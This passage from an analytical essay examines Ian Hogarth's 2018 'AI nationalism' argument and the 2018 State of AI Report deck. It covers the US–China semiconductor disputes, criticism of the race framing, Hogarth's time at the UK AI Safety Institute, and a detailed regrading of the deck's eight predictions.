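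Five more slides deal with takeovers and semiconductors. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments for risks to national security and can advise the president to block them. Benaich and Hogarth reported that the US was using CFIUS more and had stopped two important semiconductor deals within a year. They wrote that China had been buying foreign semiconductor companies because its annual semiconductor imports had reached $260 billion and its own industry was small compared with America's, and that these purchases had led to more American protectionism.

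This explanation doesn't fit every case. In the essay, Hogarth's example of US–China tension over semiconductors was Broadcom's blocked $117 billion takeover of Qualcomm, an American company. Broadcom was then based in Singapore, not China, but American officials feared that it would cut Qualcomm's research and so help the Chinese company Huawei.

The deck leaves out the essay's nine levers, its DeepMind proposal, its warnings about nationalism and its hope for a global public good. That leaves a list of state plans and blocked deals under a heading that readers could mistake for approval. Three of the deck's eight predictions, on takeovers, semiconductors and secrecy in research, also come from the essay, again without the warnings.

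### Reception and objections

The AI Now Institute called the essay "prescient" in 2024, because talk of an AI arms race had become mainstream. But it argued that the wish to beat other countries had since led British AI policy "down a blind alley", with ministers pursuing narrow measures of success, such as startup numbers and citations, instead of deciding what an AI industry should do for the economy. Its sources for such measures include a later State of AI Report.

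A more basic objection is that talk of a race can help to start one. Before Hogarth published, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) had distinguished the risks of the race narrative from those of an actual race in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, and warned that competitors might cut corners on safety or drift towards conflict. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the US–China race largely a fiction. It says that almost all the promoters of the race story are in the West, that many of them gain from it, and that the real race is between American companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to if the narrative takes hold.

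Hogarth can partly reply that he was describing something that already existed, since China had announced its plan for world leadership in July 2017, almost a year before the essay. But he also spent nine months telling politicians that a race had begun and that Britain should protect its companies. If many countries took that advice, each one's defensive measures could look aggressive to the others, and outsiders would find Orwell's distinction hard to apply.

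People still disagree about whether framing AI as a race helps smaller countries. In *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an essay collection from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, Verity Harding warns that this framing sidelines middle powers like the UK. In the same collection, Taro Kono, a former Japanese foreign minister, uses Japan's experience to argue that middle powers lose influence when they become complacent about new technology, which is close to Hogarth's view.

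In *How does AI reproduce and reinvent old nationalist projects?*, McInerney objects to the racial history behind the rhetoric, arguing that American alarm about Chinese AI draws on the "Yellow Peril", an old Western image of Asian people as a threat to civilisation. McInerney doesn't defend the Chinese government's own use of AI. McInerney's main example comes from a 2021 report by a US national security commission, and the criticism fits that commission better than it fits Hogarth, who had lived in both China and America, wrote of his affection for both, and worried about British dependence on either.

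Hogarth himself raised another objection, that research, money and talent cross borders. Between 2016 and 2017, Chinese-backed deals in American startups rose from 19 to 31, and American-backed deals in Chinese startups rose from 5 to 20. DeepMind's first investors came from Silicon Valley and Hong Kong. He replied that AI would cause so much instability that states would put their own citizens first anyway. This is a prediction, so it should be judged by what states did.

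### How the essay's forecasts turned out

Hogarth's clearest forecast, that the US would not take antitrust action against Google and Amazon, was wrong. He thought Washington would care more about its strength against China, and he quoted notes Mark Zuckerberg had prepared for a Senate hearing, which made the same argument against breaking up Facebook. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020 and over its advertising technology in January 2023, and the Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in September 2023. Judges ruled against Google in both cases, although the court in the search case refused to make it sell its Chrome browser.

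The China argument has had more success against AI regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American officials and companies use the race to argue for light rules. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, said when announcing a hearing in 2025 that the way to beat China was to innovate faster, not to burden developers with European-style regulation.

Hogarth was broadly right about state control. In 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, which is the fourth lever on his list. In April that year it told NVIDIA that the company needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, although NVIDIA had designed the chip to comply with earlier export rules. In August NVIDIA agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales in return for licences.

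Here a state left a domestic champion in private hands, but restricted its foreign sales and then asked for a share of the revenue. None of Hogarth's nine levers quite describes this, because his list is about states helping their AI companies, keeping foreigners away from them or taking them over. He expected the US government to shield such companies, but underestimated how far it would also restrict them. No government appears to have nationalised a leading AI company.

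The American lead over China has lasted, but it is now small. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested two recent open Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on cybersecurity tasks and found that they did about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap between open and closed models had been six to ten months. The test covers only one skill, but it is better evidence than a count of papers or startups because it measures what the models can do.

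Both Chinese models are open, so anyone can download and run them. This gives smaller countries an option that Hogarth didn't consider. In City AM's *UK is of ‘marginal relevance’*, Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister and former Meta executive, dismisses Britain's push for its own AI but complains of "an astonishing level of over-reliance on American tech". He proposes running open models, including Chinese ones, on British computers.

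### Hogarth in government

In June 2023, five years after the essay, Hogarth was appointed chair of the British government's AI Foundation Model Taskforce, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*. The government had announced the taskforce that April, with an initial £100 million, to help Britain build and adopt safe AI. The AI Now Institute connects the announcement with talk of "sovereign capabilities", which was close to what Hogarth had asked for in 2018. But within months the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute, which tests other people's models rather than building a British rival.

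To chair the taskforce, Hogarth had to sell his shares in three AI companies, Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, because they fell within its work. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set the price at the shares' value on the day he became chair, so that he could not profit from later events. He also gave up any personal gain from a stake in Stability AI. These rules are far stricter than the disclosure in the deck, which is a list of company names on the last page.

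In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. SC Media UK's *AI Safety Institute Takes New Name to Include Security* reports that it focuses on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crimes such as fraud. Hogarth's last published term ran to December 2025, but the institute still listed him as chair in mid-2026. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* announced a new deputy and did not mention a change of chair.

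The institute has £66 million a year, whereas Hogarth had once asked what would happen if Britain spent closer to its £45 billion defence budget on AI. The institute has still given Britain some of the influence he wanted. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar bodies in ten other countries, many of which had British help. But The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) points out that the institute has no regulatory power, so it cannot make a company hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri explain that its early access therefore depends on the goodwill of the leading labs, most of which are American.

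## How did the eight predictions fare?

Benaich and Hogarth gave their predictions twelve months to come true, so the deadline was the end of June 2019. They first graded themselves in the 2019 edition. The current grades, in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), are three hits, one partial and four misses. All eight predictions have the same wording there as on the 2018 slide.

| Prediction | Condition | Grade | Evidence the authors cite |
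|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese research | A lab in China makes a "significant research breakthrough" | Hit | Chinese labs won the ActivityNet contest and trained an ImageNet model in four minutes |
| StarCraft | DeepMind has a breakthrough in learning the game by reinforcement learning | Hit | AlphaStar beat a top player 5–0 |
| Deep learning | It keeps dominating "the discussion", with no major alternative | Partial | "Yes, but not entirely clear how to evaluate this" |
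| Drugs | The first drug discovered with machine learning gets positive trial results | Miss | "Did not happen" |
| European acquisitions | US and Chinese technology companies buy European machine learning companies for over $5 billion in total | Miss | "Did not happen" |
| Blocked takeover | An OECD government stops a US or Chinese technology company from buying a leading machine learning company worth over $100 million | Miss | "Did not happen" |
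| Semiconductors | Access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies becomes an explicit part of the US–China trade war | Miss | "Did not happen" |
| Secrecy | A major research institution "goes dark" and stops publishing key work because of geopolitical concerns | Hit | MIRI's non-disclosure policy and OpenAI's GPT-2 |

The OECD is a club of mostly rich countries that includes the US but not China.

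### A breakthrough in China

The prediction about Chinese research is a weak hit, partly because half of the evidence, the 2018 ActivityNet contest, is older than the prediction. In ActivityNet, teams build software to recognise what people are doing in videos. The contest took place at CVPR, a computer vision conference that ended six days before the deck came out. The conference ran from 18 to 23 June, according to EPFL's *31st IEEE/CVF Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR)*.

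*The ActivityNet Large-Scale Activity Recognition Challenge 2018 Summary* (Ghanem, Niebles and colleagues, 2018) lists the results of six tasks. Chinese teams came first in all six, though they shared one win with Carnegie Mellon University. In another task, Tsinghua University beat DeepMind by 21.08 to 21.03. But winning a contest doesn't show that a team has made a breakthrough.

The four-minute training run did fall within the twelve months. *Highly Scalable Deep Learning Training System with Mixed-Precision* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes how Tencent and Hong Kong Baptist University trained AlexNet, the 2012 network that originally took five to six days to train. They also trained ResNet-50, a newer and more demanding network, in 6.6 minutes on 2,048 GPUs. The best earlier GPU system had taken 15 minutes.

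In this kind of training, each GPU processes its own share of the images, and the GPUs then combine their results to update the model. With thousands of GPUs, each update covers about 64,000 images, and batches this large tend to make the finished model less accurate. Jia and colleagues used an existing method that scales the update separately for each layer, which raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 73.2% to 76.2%. They also sped up training by doing much of the arithmetic with lower-precision numbers and cutting the time the GPUs spent exchanging results.

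This was good engineering, but other groups soon went faster. By March 2019, a Fujitsu team had trained ResNet-50 in 1.2 minutes, and *Yet Another Accelerated SGD* (Yamazaki, Kasagi et al., 2019), its paper on the work, listed two other groups at about two minutes. A grade of "partial" would be fairer. A much clearer Chinese breakthrough came in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, an open model that beat OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests.

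### AlphaStar

The StarCraft prediction is the best of the eight. StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight without seeing most of what their opponent is doing. On 19 December 2018, DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the world's strongest professionals, 5–0.

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes a neural network that first learned to imitate human StarCraft players from recorded games. Imitation alone was enough to beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent 95% of the time. DeepMind then set up a league in which versions of the network played one another for 14 days and improved by reinforcement learning. The versions had different goals, such as beating one particular rival, so that they wouldn't all settle on the same strategy. Each one played the equivalent of up to 200 years of StarCraft.

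The match conditions favoured AlphaStar. Both sides played only as Protoss, one of the game's three races, and on a single map. AlphaStar received data straight from the game, so it could follow every visible unit at once, while MaNa had to move a camera. AlphaStar averaged fewer actions per minute than MaNa (277 against 390), and DeepMind argued that it won through better decisions, but acknowledged that AlphaStar's bursts of useful actions were sometimes faster than either professional's. MaNa later won an exhibition game against a version that had to use the camera, although that version had trained for only seven days.

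In October 2019, DeepMind published a second post, *AlphaStar*, about a version that used the camera, had a limit on its speed and could play all three races. It ranked above 99.8% of active players. The post came four months after the deadline, but the prediction was only that there would be a breakthrough in learning the game, and the December match was one.

### Deep learning stays dominant

Benaich and Hogarth graded themselves more harshly on deep learning, calling that prediction a partial. Deep learning continued to dominate AI, and no major alternative appeared by June 2019 or has appeared since. State of AI Report defines a partial as a prediction that was broadly right but failed a specific condition, and this one had no such condition. It deserves a hit, though not much credit, since few people in 2018 expected deep learning to lose its lead within a year.

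### Research that "goes dark"

The secrecy prediction needed a particular motive, "geopolitical concerns", and neither of the examples has it.

MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a small non-profit in Berkeley that was then working on how to make advanced AI pursue the goals people intend. MIRI announced in its *2018 Update* (2018) that most of its results would stay internal unless it specifically decided to release them. It said its researchers could think more freely if they didn't have to worry about publication, and that its half-finished ideas would be of little use to others. It also feared that some of its insights might help people build more powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it safe. None of these reasons concerned rivalry between states. MIRI was also a major institution only within a very small field, in which it counted four dedicated teams, including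 itself.

OpenAI was much better known, but it didn't go dark. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) attributes this to "concerns about malicious applications", such as misleading news articles, impersonation and spam. The closest it comes to mentioning geopolitics is noting that some malicious actors are political. OpenAI published a technical paper and a small version of the model on the same day, and a larger version in May. It eventually released the full model too, as announced in *GPT-2 1.5B release*.

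Without the motive, the prediction is only that some lab will keep something secret. Benaich and Hogarth could count it as partly correct under their own rules, because MIRI stopped publishing most of its work. Counting it as a miss is just as reasonable, because the motive linked the prediction to Hogarth's argument that states would compete over AI.

AI labs have since become more secretive, but mostly for other reasons. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training method, citing competition and safety.

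### Semiconductors and the trade war

"Miss" looks too harsh for the semiconductor prediction, because the trade war came close to meeting the condition in the year after the deck.

In October 2018 the US put Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese maker of memory chips, on its Entity List, so companies needed a licence to export American technology to it. The Chinese government had set up Jinhua in 2016 with technology support from UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker, according to DW's *US bans sales to Fujian Jinhua*. The American company Micron was suing both companies for allegedly stealing trade secrets. UMC had sued Micron in China, where a court temporarily banned Micron from selling 26 products, according to eeNews Europe's *US ban set to thwart Chinese DRAM entry*. Days after the listing, American prosecutors announced criminal charges against UMC and Jinhua.

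A Taiwanese company was therefore central to the dispute, but the US didn't explicitly raise access to that company as an issue. The Department of Commerce's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018) justified the listing by the threat to American companies that supply memory chips for military systems, and didn't mention UMC or Taiwan.

In May 2019 the US added Huawei to the same list. White & Case's *US designates Huawei to Entity List, issues temporary general license* (2019) explains that the restrictions also covered foreign-made goods containing more than a minimum share of controlled American content. Taipei Times (2019) reported that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made chips for Huawei, put the American share of its content at under 25% and expected to keep supplying Huawei much as before. So the US had restricted Huawei's access to American suppliers but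 not, in practice, to TSMC, its most important Taiwanese supplier.

China then summoned Samsung and SK Hynix, along with several Western companies, in early June 2019 and warned of "dire consequences" if they cooperated with the American ban, according to a New York Times report cited in The Nation (Thailand)'s *S Korean tech giants caught in a bind*. The warnings may have been milder. The Daily Star's *China calls in foreign tech firms after Huawei sales ban* quotes someone briefed on an American company's meeting, who called the tone "much softer" than expected and said there were no ultimatums.

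These meetings took place three weeks before the deadline and concerned whether South Korean chipmakers would keep supplying China. But they were private and accounts differ, so "explicit" is too strong and a partial grade fits best.

The prediction came true in full in May 2020. The US extended its rules to chips that foreign companies made for Huawei with American technology, so a low American share no longer protected TSMC. Suppliers needed a licence if they knew the goods were going to one of the listed Huawei companies (Skadden, 2020). TSMC reportedly stopped taking new orders from Huawei, its second-largest customer after Apple (Silicon Republic, *TSMC cuts off chip orders from Huawei due to new US restrictions*, 2020).

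The US has since gone much further. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) announced restrictions on China as a whole. The restrictions are hard to enforce without Taiwanese help. In October 2024 TSMC stopped supplying a customer whose chips had ended up at Huawei, according to Fortune's *TSMC cuts off customer secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024). In 2025 the US also withdrew the standing permission that let Samsung and SK Hynix bring American equipment into their Chinese factories, and replaced it with annual licences.

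State of AI Report now describes the prediction as right about the direction but wrong about the timing, and says that chips were at the centre of export controls by 2022. It could have given the date as 2020, but the prediction would still be wrong, because it had a twelve-month deadline and took 23 months to come true. State of AI Report accepts that missing the deadline should count against the prediction.

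### Drugs, acquisitions and a blocked takeover

No drug discovered with machine learning had produced convincing trial results by June 2019. The best later candidate is rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres over twelve weeks in the group on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group. This is encouraging, but the trial was small and short, and was designed mainly to test safety.

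Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, has stronger results. In late 2025 its owner, Takeda, announced that the drug had met its main goals in two large late-stage trials. Its link to machine learning is weaker, because its discoverers relied heavily on software that simulates the physics of how molecules bind. Whether the drug counts depends on what "discovered using machine learning" means. Benaich and Hogarth didn't define the phrase or say whether an early safety trial would be enough. On any sensible reading, though, the prediction was years too early.

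The prediction about European acquisitions is easier to check because it has a dollar threshold, but Benaich and Hogarth set it very high. Typical deals were still small by comparison years later, when AI had attracted far more money. AMD bought the Finnish company Silo AI for about $665 million in 2024, and Workday bought the Swedish company Sana for about $1.1 billion in 2025. Thoma Bravo paid about $5.3 billion for Darktrace, but it is a private equity firm and wouldn't have counted as a technology company.

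Governments had the means to block a takeover. The deck reported that France had decided to require government approval for foreign takeovers of AI companies, and the US already had CFIUS. The closest later case is NVIDIA's attempt to buy Arm, a British chip designer. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* recounts that the two sides gave up in February 2022 because of regulatory challenges. American regulators had sued to stop the deal, but no government formally blocked it, and Arm isn't a machine learning company. Benaich and Hogarth made a separate prediction about the deal in 2020, which was correct.

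### How the score changes with the grades

The strict hit rate counts only full hits:

3 ÷ 8 = 37.5%

The half-credit score counts the partial as half a hit:

(3 + 0.5) ÷ 8 = 43.75%, or about 44%

Both depend heavily on the disputed grades.

| Grading | Hits | Partials | Strict hit rate | Half-credit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 3 | 1 | 37.5% | 44% |
| Secrecy becomes a miss | 2 | 1 | 25% | 31% |
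| Secrecy becomes a miss, Chinese research a partial | 1 | 2 | 12.5% | 25% |
| Semiconductors become a partial | 3 | 2 | 37.5% | 50% |
| Deep learning becomes a hit | 4 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Chinese research, secrecy and semiconductors become partials, deep learning a hit | 2 | 3 | 25% | 44% |

The last row follows the published rules most closely. Its half-credit score matches the one from Benaich and Hogarth's grades, because they were too generous on two predictions and too harsh on two others. The strict score is lower, with the StarCraft and deep learning predictions as the only hits.

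### The later editions

Across all editions up to 2025, State of AI Report has graded 69 predictions as 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. That is a strict hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partials. The 2018 edition has the lowest half-credit score of the eight editions, just below 2025's 45%, although the 2025 edition has a lower strict hit rate, with two hits out of ten. None of the eleven predictions in *The Calls We Got Right* comes from 2018.

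The low score in 2018 could easily be bad luck. If each prediction independently had a 48% chance of success, an edition with eight predictions would get three or fewer right about 41% of the time.

Accuracy also depended on the subject. In an analysis of the 2018 to 2024 editions, State of AI Report found that its predictions scored 75% on industry and 63% on research, but 38% on both geopolitics and investment. It concluded that it was better at predicting what AI developers would do than what governments and dealmakers would. The 2018 list fits this pattern, since three of its four misses were about governments or acquisitions.

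### The limits of self-grading

Benaich and Hogarth chose, worded and graded the predictions. State of AI Report acknowledges that this involves judgment and advises readers to be suspicious of partial grades, but says anyone can disagree because it publishes a justification for every grade. That holds for the secrecy prediction, where the cited evidence is enough to show the problem, but less so for the four misses, where "Did not happen" gives readers nothing to check. For the semiconductor prediction, that phrase leaves out Jinhua, Huawei and the meetings with South Korean companies.

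Some later predictions were also graded generously. In 2023 the report predicted that an AI-generated song would reach the top ten of the main American singles chart or Spotify's top hits of 2024. This was graded a hit on the evidence of one song that had "already" done this and another that reached number 27 in Germany. Another 2023 prediction, that a large AI company would acquire a chip company, was also graded a hit. State of AI Report says that it never edits a prediction after publication, but according to its own note on this one, the 2024 edition broadened "acquires" to "acquires or builds".

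State of AI Report also argues in its defence that it prefers to predict unusual events, which is harder, because forecasting "nothing unusual" would score well but tell readers little. This is a fair point about the 2018 predictions on drugs, acquisitions and takeovers. But some of its correct predictions were that little would change, including the 2019 prediction that no self-driving company would drive more than 15 million miles that year (the leader drove 1.45 million) and the 2024 prediction that NVIDIA's challengers would fail to noticeably weaken its position.

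Outsiders find it hard to judge in advance how difficult a prediction is. *The Year AI Went Industrial*, the education company DeepLearning.AI's review of the 2025 edition, said that most of that year's predictions seemed "like matters of course", but only two of the ten were hits.

The deck gives no probabilities, so readers couldn't tell which predictions Benaich and Hogarth considered long shots and which they considered near certainties. That also makes their four misses hard to judge. If they thought each of the four had a 10% chance, they should have expected to miss all four about two times in three, and the misses are little evidence of poor judgment. If they thought each had a 90% chance, they were badly overconfident.
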